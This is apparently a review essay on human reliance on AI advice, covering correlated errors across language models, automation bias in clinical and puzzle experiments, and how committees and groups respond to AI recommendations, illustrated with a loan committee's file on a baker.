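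In a third experiment, with 336 people, participants could ask for a second opinion when they wanted one. Overall, the results were much the same. But people who asked at least once followed fewer wrong recommendations than comparable people who could not ask, and did not reject more correct ones. This happened only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. The comparison was exploratory and involved people who chose to ask, so it is weaker evidence than the main results, but it favours letting a loan officer request a colleague's view over attaching one to every file.

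### Panels of AI advisers

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied the effect of adding advisers when all of them are machines. They asked 348 people in total to predict whether someone earned over $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Each person made 50 predictions, first alone and then with advice from one, three or five AI advisers. The advisers were decision trees, simple models that sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and each was right exactly 70% of the time.

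Three advisers were better than one on two of the tasks. On the income task, average accuracy was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. If the advisers' mistakes had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But the advisers were all trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many mistakes.

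Unanimous panels of advisers were usually right, and following them often helped. But when a unanimous panel of three was wrong about an income, people who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when one of the three advisers disagreed with the others. Unanimity also made people more confident, as agreement among a group of people can.

In panels of five, a single dissenter also made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer, at least when predicting reoffending and dates. A 3–2 split seemed mainly to confuse people, who were no more accurate after the advice than before it and became less confident on two of the tasks. Giving the advisers human names, faces and a conversational tone made no significant difference to accuracy.

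### Different models, same mistakes

A panel's unanimous agreement is strong evidence only if its members fail for different reasons, and language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

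Newer measurements find the same problem in several kinds of work:

- In law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.
- In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.
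- In judging how one sentence relates to another, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models contained about as much information as two independent votes, and did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

Comparing models two at a time can understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Voting cannot produce the right answer to these problems because none of the models has it. The 5.2% is a rough estimate because it represents only 17 problems. Some shared errors may come from faulty questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) raises this possibility about a small set of science questions on which models from OpenAI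 and Anthropic were confident in the same wrong answers.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

rate of false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, they would both accept 4% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to 8.8%. In the worst cases among the 15 models that Gorbett and colleagues tested, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

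The formula also explains why a second model from another developer may help little. When Gorbett and colleagues judged claims by reading the models' internal states, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading those states, false agreement rose slightly. A second model that is less like the first but makes more mistakes can also leave the lender no better off.

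Choosing models for how differently they behave may work better than choosing by brand. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by measuring how well their answers to everyday prompts compressed together. Answers with similar structure compress well together, which suggests that the models produce text in similar ways. Panels of five models chosen to be as different as possible by this measure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable panels. The improvement is modest, partly because current models don't differ very much.

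Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't require knowing the right answers, in which both models judge each claim and its opposite separately. If both models accept "the baker will repay" and also accept "the baker will default", they must share a mistake. Passing the check doesn't prove that the models are right, because two models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one would also pass.

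None of these methods would expose the wrong court judgment in the baker's file. Two very different models given the same file will both count the judgment against the baker, and so will a colleague who reads that file. An extract from the court register would add more than any of them because it comes from outside the file.

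## Do individuals notice when the machine is wrong?

An extract from the court register would settle the question of the baker's judgment, but nobody will ask for one until somebody on the committee doubts the recommendation. Researchers have studied whether people have such doubts by giving them advice they know to be wrong. In most of the experiments, the researchers planted the errors or used a weak model. These experiments measure how people respond to a mistake, but the overall effect of today's systems also depends on how often they make one.

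### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but which the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

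| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists saw a suggestion with every scan they rated, so the 60-point gap in the first row combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use and that no patient depended on the ratings.

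A system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. These misses are omission errors, like those Skitka's students made when their computer aid did not alert them to an event.

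Yet AI support has improved real breast screening. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard practice of two radiologists reading each scan. Both results can be true because a radiologist who is easily misled by wrong suggestions can still find more cancers with a system that rarely makes them.

### Puzzles with a chatbot

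*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people solved short problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short justification either way.

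In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. People with it solved 71.0% of the problems it got right and 31.5% of those it got wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the problems, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People who trusted AI more followed more of the wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer.

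Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which someone gives a tool a defined task, such as doing a sum on a calculator, and continues to reason about the result.

However, surrender describes how people were thinking, and the experiments recorded only their answers. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of first, and people without the chatbot got more than half of the problems wrong, so many people who "followed" a wrong answer would probably have given it anyway. The 14-point drop in accuracy, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is therefore a better measure of the harm than the 79.8% figure, although it includes the many problems on which people never opened the chatbot.

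People with access to the chatbot scored about five points higher on average than people without it, even though it was wrong about half the time. Given how much its right answers helped and its wrong answers hurt in this experiment, access would have raised scores as long as the chatbot was right on more than about 36% of the problems. Current models are right far more often than that on short puzzles.

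### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A committee member who is unsure about the baker can also suspend judgment by holding the file until the court replies. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how advice affects whether people suspend judgment. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and always let them decline to answer. The AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

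| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In the first four experiments people chose whether to ask for the advice, and in experiment 4 it appeared automatically, with much the same results. When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with it only 9.2%. The advice must therefore have replaced some right answers, as well as supplying answers where people had none.

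In Experiment 2, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. With no AI and no money at stake, their average confidence of 29.6 closely matched their accuracy of 28%. With AI, confidence rose to 75.9 while accuracy fell to 10%, an extreme case of false certainty.

Paying for accuracy helped a little. People earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if they had a better than even chance of being right. In experiment 2, when money was at stake, the average number of questions on which people with AI asked for advice fell from 5.4 to 4.9, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. But they still declined to answer only 2% of the time. On these averages, someone with AI would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, and someone without it about 8 cents. In experiments 3 and 4, money made people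 with AI decline about six percentage points more often, but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues picked questions that the model would fail. When they tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three missed the hardest question but often got the others right. If participants had used one of those models, answering more questions instead of saying "I don't know" would often have been sensible. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right. The experiments do show that people did not treat their own ignorance of a film as a reason to doubt an answer they could not check.

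### Does advice always raise confidence?

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot were more confident than those without it (77% compared with 65%), even though about half of its answers were wrong. In the third experiment, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong, but they were still right more often when they felt surer.

The effect extends to tasks with no single right answer. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a staff retreat. In a study of 300 people, those randomly assigned to receive an AI-written plan became more confident in both the AI and themselves. The researchers had removed one key step from each AI plan, and people who relied on the advice tended to miss that step, though they wrote more detailed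 plans. It may be especially hard to notice what a long, fluent answer leaves out, as with the baker's school contract, which was missing from the model's form.

According to *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, people who made diagnostic decisions unaided had the best match between confidence and accuracy. Those helped only with judgment became overconfident, while those helped with both memory and judgment became underconfident.

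Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, tested 259 Swedish physicians and medical students on 21 pictures of children's eardrums. Participants saw the pictures first without AI and then with invented AI diagnoses, 18 of which were right. Their average confidence rose from 4.0 to 4.3 on a six-point scale when the AI was right, and stayed at 3.2 when it was wrong. But their accuracy on the three pictures with wrong diagnoses fell from 41% to 25%. Some participants apparently sensed a problem but still changed a right answer.

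### Professionals who kept their own answers

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence against a general tendency to defer to AI. In the study, 223 dermatologists each judged whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant, saw the AI's rating, and could then revise their own. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate. It was wrong on five of the 24 lesions.

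Dermatologists who had the right answer kept it 85.6% of the time when the AI was wrong, but those who had the wrong answer switched to the right one only 10% of the time when the AI was right. They kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 1,245 times, and gave up a right answer for a wrong one only 82 times. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, whereas copying the AI would have produced 79%.

The scoring exaggerates this stubbornness somewhat. The dermatologists answered on a scale from 0 to 100, and Küper and colleagues counted anything near the middle as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from "probably benign" to "unsure" after seeing a correct warning would count as having ignored it.

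*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an American study in which 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, judged 21 invented cases, each with an AI recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. The clinicians rated these about 0.8 points less trustworthy than the right ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them. They also rejected 16% of the right ones. People evidently can notice a problem without acting on it, so a committee member can find an AI recommendation odd without voting any differently.

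### What explains the difference

The four experiments in the table below compared accuracy with and without AI on the same kinds of question. The figures are changes in percentage points.

| Experiment | How often the AI was right | Change when it was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment: puzzles | About half the time | +25 | −14 | About +5 |
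| Hedman and colleagues: eardrums | 86% | +16 | −16 | +11 |
| Küper and colleagues: skin lesions | 79% | +3 | −7 | +1 |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, no money at stake: film details | Almost never | Not measured | −18 | −18 |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy in all four, but people ended up worse off overall only in the last. The dermatologists lost the least from wrong advice and gained the least from right advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed data from several experiments and found the same trade-off between individuals in a task about art. The people who best resisted wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right. Some of what looks like vigilance may therefore be a general reluctance to change one's mind.

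Expertise accounts for part of the variation. In Liu's reanalysis, wrong advice lowered novices' accuracy by 17.2 percentage points in the art task and dermatologists' accuracy by 7.1 points on skin lesions. In Küper's study, more experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a very small study, found that when the software's suggestion was wrong, trainees got every case wrong, while fully trained clinicians got two-thirds right. Only about ten decisions in the study involved a wrong suggestion, so the true difference could easily be much smaller.

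But experience offers limited protection. On the three eardrum pictures with wrong AI diagnoses, accuracy fell from 56% to 36% among physicians with at least 11 years of experience, and from 35% to 17% among medical students. The experienced physicians remained more accurate mainly because they were more accurate to begin with. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

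Whether people notice an error also depends on what the task lets them check. A dermatologist looking at a lesion has an opinion and can look again after seeing the advice, while someone who has forgotten a film has nothing to compare with the AI's answer. The puzzles fall in between, because everything needed to check the answer is in the question, but checking takes effort. Someone reviewing a loan file can form an opinion on most of it and look again, as the dermatologist can. But the court judgment is like the forgotten film, because nothing in the file shows that it belongs to another business.

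People probably also behave differently depending on how often the AI errs, so the losses in the table may change as systems improve. Dratsch's ten correct suggestions were meant to build trust, and a system that had been right a thousand times might build more. In a chess experiment that Liu reanalysed, players' performance fell sharply when the AI's quality dropped partway through, then partly recovered as they adapted. These experiments differ in several ways, and none shows how much each factor contributes.

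### Deciding before seeing the advice

A popular remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that they can compare the two. It is worth using only if it leads people to reject mainly the AI's wrong answers, because general scepticism made the loan officer in the earlier example lose more right answers than they gained.

People who answer before seeing the AI's advice can still abandon a right answer when the advice is wrong. The dermatologists in Küper's study answered first and kept 86% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but the Swedish physicians and students, who also answered first, kept 46%. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice from the start, so neither can show what effect answering first had.

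Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues made that comparison in 2022, with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so they also rejected more good advice. They found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording the answer added little or no time to the task.

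An organisation can avoid some of that loss by not asking the person to weigh the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent judgments from people and AI improves accuracy. At the lender, the officer and the model would each score the baker separately, and a fixed rule would combine the scores or send large disagreements to the committee. This prevents the officer from copying the model, but also from spotting an error in its list of inputs. The committee could still spot one if it looks at the list later.

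### Pauses and advice on request

In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's advice. One design made people answer before seeing the advice, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. People using these designs followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately saw the advice with an explanation, but they still followed it too often. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

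A pause gives people time, but they may not use it to look for errors. Shaw and Nave's second experiment tested the effect of time pressure by giving half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per problem. On a problem without AI, 46.9% of people with unlimited time were right, compared with 32.6% of those with the limit. But when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 75% of the time without a limit and 72% with one. Extra time made them better at solving the problems but not noticeably better at rejecting wrong answers. For the credit committee, a 30-second wait on each of its 15 files would add less than eight minutes, which is worth it if members use the wait to open the file.

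Evidence is mixed on whether people resist bad advice better when they see it only on request. Liu cites a 2025 study by Nair and colleagues in which people were less susceptible to misleading advice when they had requested it. In the film experiments, however, people who could choose whether to see the advice did barely better than those who saw it automatically. With no money at stake, those who could choose were right 11% of the time, compared with 7% for the others. They asked for help with more than five of the six questions on average, so the choice gave them little protection.

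### Explanations and citations

Explanations can make a bad recommendation more convincing, though they might also expose it. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Explanations that make an answer easy to check may help people notice errors more than those that only justify it.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied citations, which should in principle allow such a check. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with links to its sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could then change their own answer. The researchers planted no errors,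 so the experiment comes closer than most to measuring a net effect. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

What they did depended heavily on what they thought of the citations.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
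| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians had good reason to use citations as a guide. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the three saw support for its answer and 66% when they did not. But most of the physicians who had known the right answer accepted a wrong one when its citation was convincing. Rejecting unsupported answers also made physicians miss corrections. The right-hand column contains 33 missed corrections, compared with 23 right answers that physicians kept.

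Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign good and bad citations, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. A plausible wrong answer to a hard question could persuade a physician by itself and also make a loosely related source seem to support it. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, which is well behind current models. A better model would make fewer mistakes, though the remaining ones might be harder to spot.

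### Showing the AI's uncertainty

An AI that reports how sure it is could help people focus on checking the answers that need it. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and were right more often. They still followed some wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

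Confidence scores may do less to help people notice an AI's errors. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found in 2020 that showing an AI's confidence helped people trust it more when it was surer, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. The invented AI in the eardrum study displayed a probability for each diagnosis, and people still followed its wrong diagnoses.

A display like this can help only if the AI's confidence is lower when it is wrong. Suppose the lender's model flags 30 of its 100 recommendations as uncertain, and those 30 include ten of its 15 errors. The model is then right on 20 of the 30 flagged recommendations and 65 of the other 70. An officer who accepted the 70 unflagged recommendations and decided the flagged files without the AI would have to get at least 21 of the 30 right to do better than the model. Flagged files are likely to be hard for people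 too. If the model were as confident in its errors as in its correct answers, the flags would not help the officer find the errors and might make the unflagged ones look safer.

### Pay, feedback and training

Shaw and Nave's third experiment produced the most selective improvement, with people rejecting more of the chatbot's wrong answers but not more of its right ones. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every problem whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among participants without this pay or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%.

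The pay and feedback seem to have made people try harder in general. On a problem without AI, 64.2% of them were right, compared with 42.4% of the other group. When the chatbot was wrong, their accuracy was 45.5%, compared with 30.7% in the other group. But wrong advice still did at least as much damage to them, since their accuracy was almost 19 points lower than without AI, while the other group's was about 12 points lower.

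The experiment also can't separate the effects of pay and feedback. Pay alone had little effect in the film experiments. The nurses in Choudhury's study received points and feedback after every case and still accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

There is little evidence so far that training helps. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound ones, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. In another experiment that Liu reanalysed, a logic tutorial improved people's assessment of their own performance, but they did no better when the AI was wrong.

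Immediate feedback is also hard to provide outside a laboratory. A loan officer may wait months or years to find out whether a borrower repaid.

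## Does a group correct the machine or fall silent?

Most people in the experiments on wrong advice worked alone, but the baker's file goes to a committee of three. One prediction is that a group will catch more mistakes because more people have a chance to spot them. If each member independently had a 30% chance of noticing a wrong recommendation, at least one would notice 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). The opposite prediction is that the group will settle on the machine's answer. All three members read it before anyone speaks, so their judgments aren't independent, and a member with doubts has to persuade two colleagues who have already seen a reason to disagree with that member.

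### Groups that followed the AI more often

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared 93 people working alone with 92 groups, mostly of strangers recruited through a website for odd jobs. Everyone predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, and saw a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial tool that several American states have used. They practised on eight defendants, learning the actual outcome after each one, and then judged six more. The groups were meant to have three members, who discussed each defendant in a text chat and all had to choose the same answer before moving on.

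Groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. This makes sense because the tool was right about only 56.7% of the 30 defendants the researchers drew on. Suppose a group follows such a tool 10 percentage points more often than an individual does, whether the tool is right or wrong. The group gains about 5.7 right answers per 100 cases and loses about 4.3, so its accuracy rises by only about 1.4 points. With a tool that is right 85% of the time, accuracy would rise by seven points. The experiment therefore shows that groups can be more inclined than individuals to follow an AI, but not that this makes their decisions worse.

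This may happen because, in the chat logs, members used COMPAS's prediction as a reference point for their own first opinions and sometimes used it to break the tie when they disagreed. Two members of the credit committee who couldn't agree about the baker might likewise follow the AI's recommendation. That recommendation would then settle the decision, even though the lender installed the AI only to advise.

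Groups whose members disagreed more followed COMPAS less often, but their predictions were no more accurate or fair. Chiang and colleagues measured this disagreement before the main experiment by comparing how much each member's predictions depended on a defendant's race and on the seriousness of the charge.

Groups did have some advantages. They were more confident than individuals when they overturned a wrong recommendation, and their accuracy differed less between Black and White defendants. But assignment to groups was not fully random, because the researchers moved anyone who waited more than five minutes for teammates into the individual condition. Groups also had to answer unanimously, which probably made the AI's recommendation more attractive as a tiebreaker than it would be to a committee that can record a split vote. Chiang and colleagues later tested AI devil's advocates as a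 remedy.

### Groups that followed it less often

A smaller experiment found the opposite. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave 19 logic puzzles to 46 master's students, 22 working alone and 24 in groups of four. A simulated AI gave prepared answers, 13 correct and six wrong, and the first nine were all correct to build trust. Every student answered privately before seeing the AI's answer. Some groups then discussed the puzzle before seeing the AI's answer, and others discussed it afterwards.

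| Who gave the final answer | Right |
|---|---|
| The AI alone | 68.4% |
| One student with the AI | 69.1% |
| A group that discussed the puzzle first | 75.0% |
| A group that saw the AI's answer first | 78.9% |

Groups were less likely than individuals to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and no more likely to keep a wrong answer when the AI was right. General scepticism does not produce this selective improvement. But there were only a few groups, and neither kind was significantly more accurate than the AI alone.

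Natali and colleagues' error counts cast doubt on their conclusion that discussion with peers improves performance more than anything else. In the groups that discussed the puzzles before seeing the AI's advice, combining members' private answers, with more weight on the confident ones, would have produced 38 errors. Discussion reduced this to 32, and the AI's advice with another minute of discussion reduced it to 19. After discussion alone, these groups were right about 58% of the time, compared with 69% for individuals using the AI. The results better support the view that groups made good use of the advice than the view that they could have done without it.

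Groups that talked before seeing the AI's advice were harder to mislead but also rejected more good advice. The reason is unclear. Natali and colleagues suspect that these groups had become attached to their joint answer. But these groups also had only one minute to consider the advice, while the others had two, so they may just have run out of time.

The two experiments probably disagree partly because a logic puzzle has an answer people can prove. A student who sees why one pair of numbers breaks the pattern can show the other three, even if the student is shy and the AI sounds certain. Members of the COMPAS groups had no way to prove whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. They also saw the tool's prediction straight away, while the students had first committed to private answers.

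Evidence from real workplaces is more limited. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment with an algorithmic tool in child protection, suggests that deciding in teams may have contributed to the tool's success. But the researchers could not compare teams with individuals, so this remains a plausible guess.

### An AI teammate that talks too much

A committee member who thinks the court judgment is odd has to say so, and somebody else has to take up the point. An AI that joins the conversation could make both less likely. Nia Nixon and colleagues tested the effect on conversation in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026), and SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes their findings in detail. Small groups at the University of California, Irvine, had about 18 minutes to decide by text chat whether to send rescuers after a climber stranded near a summit. Partway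 through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. Seventeen groups had three students, and the other 16 had two students and a Google AI model that took part as a peer called Clever Lamarr.

The AI talked the most in all 16 of its groups, but its messages contained less new information than the students' did. Students in these groups also responded less to each other than students in the all-student groups. Their average score for taking up other people's points was 0.065, compared with 0.098, and others took up their points less too. They felt that influence was less equal among members and reported a weaker sense of belonging, though the difference in belonging was of borderline statistical significance. The gap did not widen during the session, so it apparently did not come from students gradually tiring of the AI.

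Each group with an AI had one fewer human, which makes these differences hard to interpret. A student with one human teammate has fewer human contributions to respond to than a student with two, whether or not an AI is present. SmarterArticles points out that each student in the AI groups also contributed less, even though having one fewer person should have left them more room to talk. But Nixon and colleagues' method normally scores participation against an equal share of the conversation, so one very talkative member lowers everyone else's score. Adding an AI to groups of three students, or comparing the AI groups with pairs of students, would have been a cleaner test.

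Graffius (2026) adds in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* that the experiment used a single AI with a fixed personality in groups that had only just met. A quieter AI, or one with a defined role, might have had no such effect. The students who felt least valued were in the groups where the AI dominated most, but Nixon and colleagues did not vary how much it talked. They also had no strong measure of decision quality. The experiment gives reason to worry that objections will go unanswered, but it can't show that groups with an AI miss more mistakes.

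The pattern has appeared with other AI teammates. In an earlier study from the same laboratory, Choi (2025) found that a teammate based on GPT-4 often did the most to direct the group's thinking. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) studied teams of people and an AI agent who had to operate controls together. The agent spoke more often and for longer than its human teammates, but mixed teams communicated less overall than all-human teams. The researchers think communicating less may have contributed to the mixed teams' poorer performance.

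### Borrowed words and borrowed attention

An AI can also influence a discussion it takes no part in. In the first of two experiments in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) asked 97 people to answer customer complaints with help from ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the chatbot either warm or formal. Afterwards, each person talked face to face for about five minutes with an interviewer who did not know which version the person had used.

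People tended to repeat words from their own version of the chatbot. Their remarks contained an average of 3.00 words that it had used, compared with 2.79 used by a chatbot of the other kind. This comparison accounts for words that anyone discussing a complaint would use, such as "response". The difference is small, about one extra word in every five remarks, but it appeared in a later conversation with a person, when the chatbot was no longer present.

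The second experiment is closer to a committee meeting. Twenty teams of three or four spent 40 minutes on a video call working out the hidden rules of a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. At fixed intervals they heard recorded hints from a voice that the researchers had introduced as an AI. The hints were useful for some teams and misleading or irrelevant for others, and the voice was either human or robotic.

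Teams talked more about whatever the voice had just mentioned. They also picked up some of its vocabulary, although 77% of participants did not regard it as a member of the team. When the hints were poor, teams adopted its terms for minor parts of the puzzle but not for the central ones. People can evidently resist a source on the question they are thinking about while it still influences how they talk about other things.

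This matters for the baker because a recommendation also influences what a group discusses. The committee will probably spend its time on the inputs listed on the screen, and a member would have to change the subject to bring up the school contract.

This kind of influence doesn't necessarily make a group less accurate, since a team that heeds a good hint should do better. The effect isn't unique to AI either. Riedl and colleagues think a printed instruction sheet would probably have similar effects, though someone can read and edit the sheet beforehand. The second experiment had only five teams in each version, so its more detailed findings are tentative. In one such finding, a robotic voice giving useless hints seemed to bring a team closer together, perhaps because the members united against it.

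### Asking colleagues or asking ChatGPT

If an AI can do some of a colleague's work, a lender may wonder whether its committee needs three people. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a field experiment in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on real product problems, alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. People working alone with AI performed as well as pairs without it.

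Without the AI, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but with it both groups produced a balance of the two. That is useful to someone working alone, but it could be a drawback on a committee, where members who all consulted the same AI might arrive with similar proposals and blind spots. The experiment measured how good the proposals were, not whether a second person caught the AI's mistakes, so the lender can't use it to decide whether it needs a second person.

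A forecasting experiment is less favourable to AI. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed nearly 300 executives and managers a chart of Nvidia's recent share price and asked them to predict the price a month later. Half could then ask ChatGPT questions, while the other half talked to each other. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and too confident, and their revised forecasts were worse than their first ones. The peer group became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

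*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that everyone made a private forecast before consulting ChatGPT or colleagues, but the ChatGPT users still made worse predictions. *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* suggests that the chatbot's authoritative tone and detailed answers reassured people, whereas colleagues met a bold forecast with some scepticism.

But everyone predicted the same share over the same month, so hundreds of forecasts amount to one test. If Nvidia's price had soared, the optimists would have been more accurate. The rise in confidence is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on what the price did. The poor forecasts may also have been more than bad luck. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns*, found that language models expect recent trends to continue more than they do, are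 too optimistic on average, and give ranges that are too narrow. A chart of a fast-rising share would bring out all of these faults.

None of the executives discussed ChatGPT's answer with colleagues, though a committee would. The experiment suggests that people restrain each other's optimism when they talk. It did not test whether they would still do so if they had a confident AI forecast.

### Settling too early without any pressure to agree

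A group can settle on an unfounded view even without groupthink, when nobody cares about consensus and everyone reasons well. Gao and Bai (2025) show this with an imaginary job market in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*. A later version of the paper is titled *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*.

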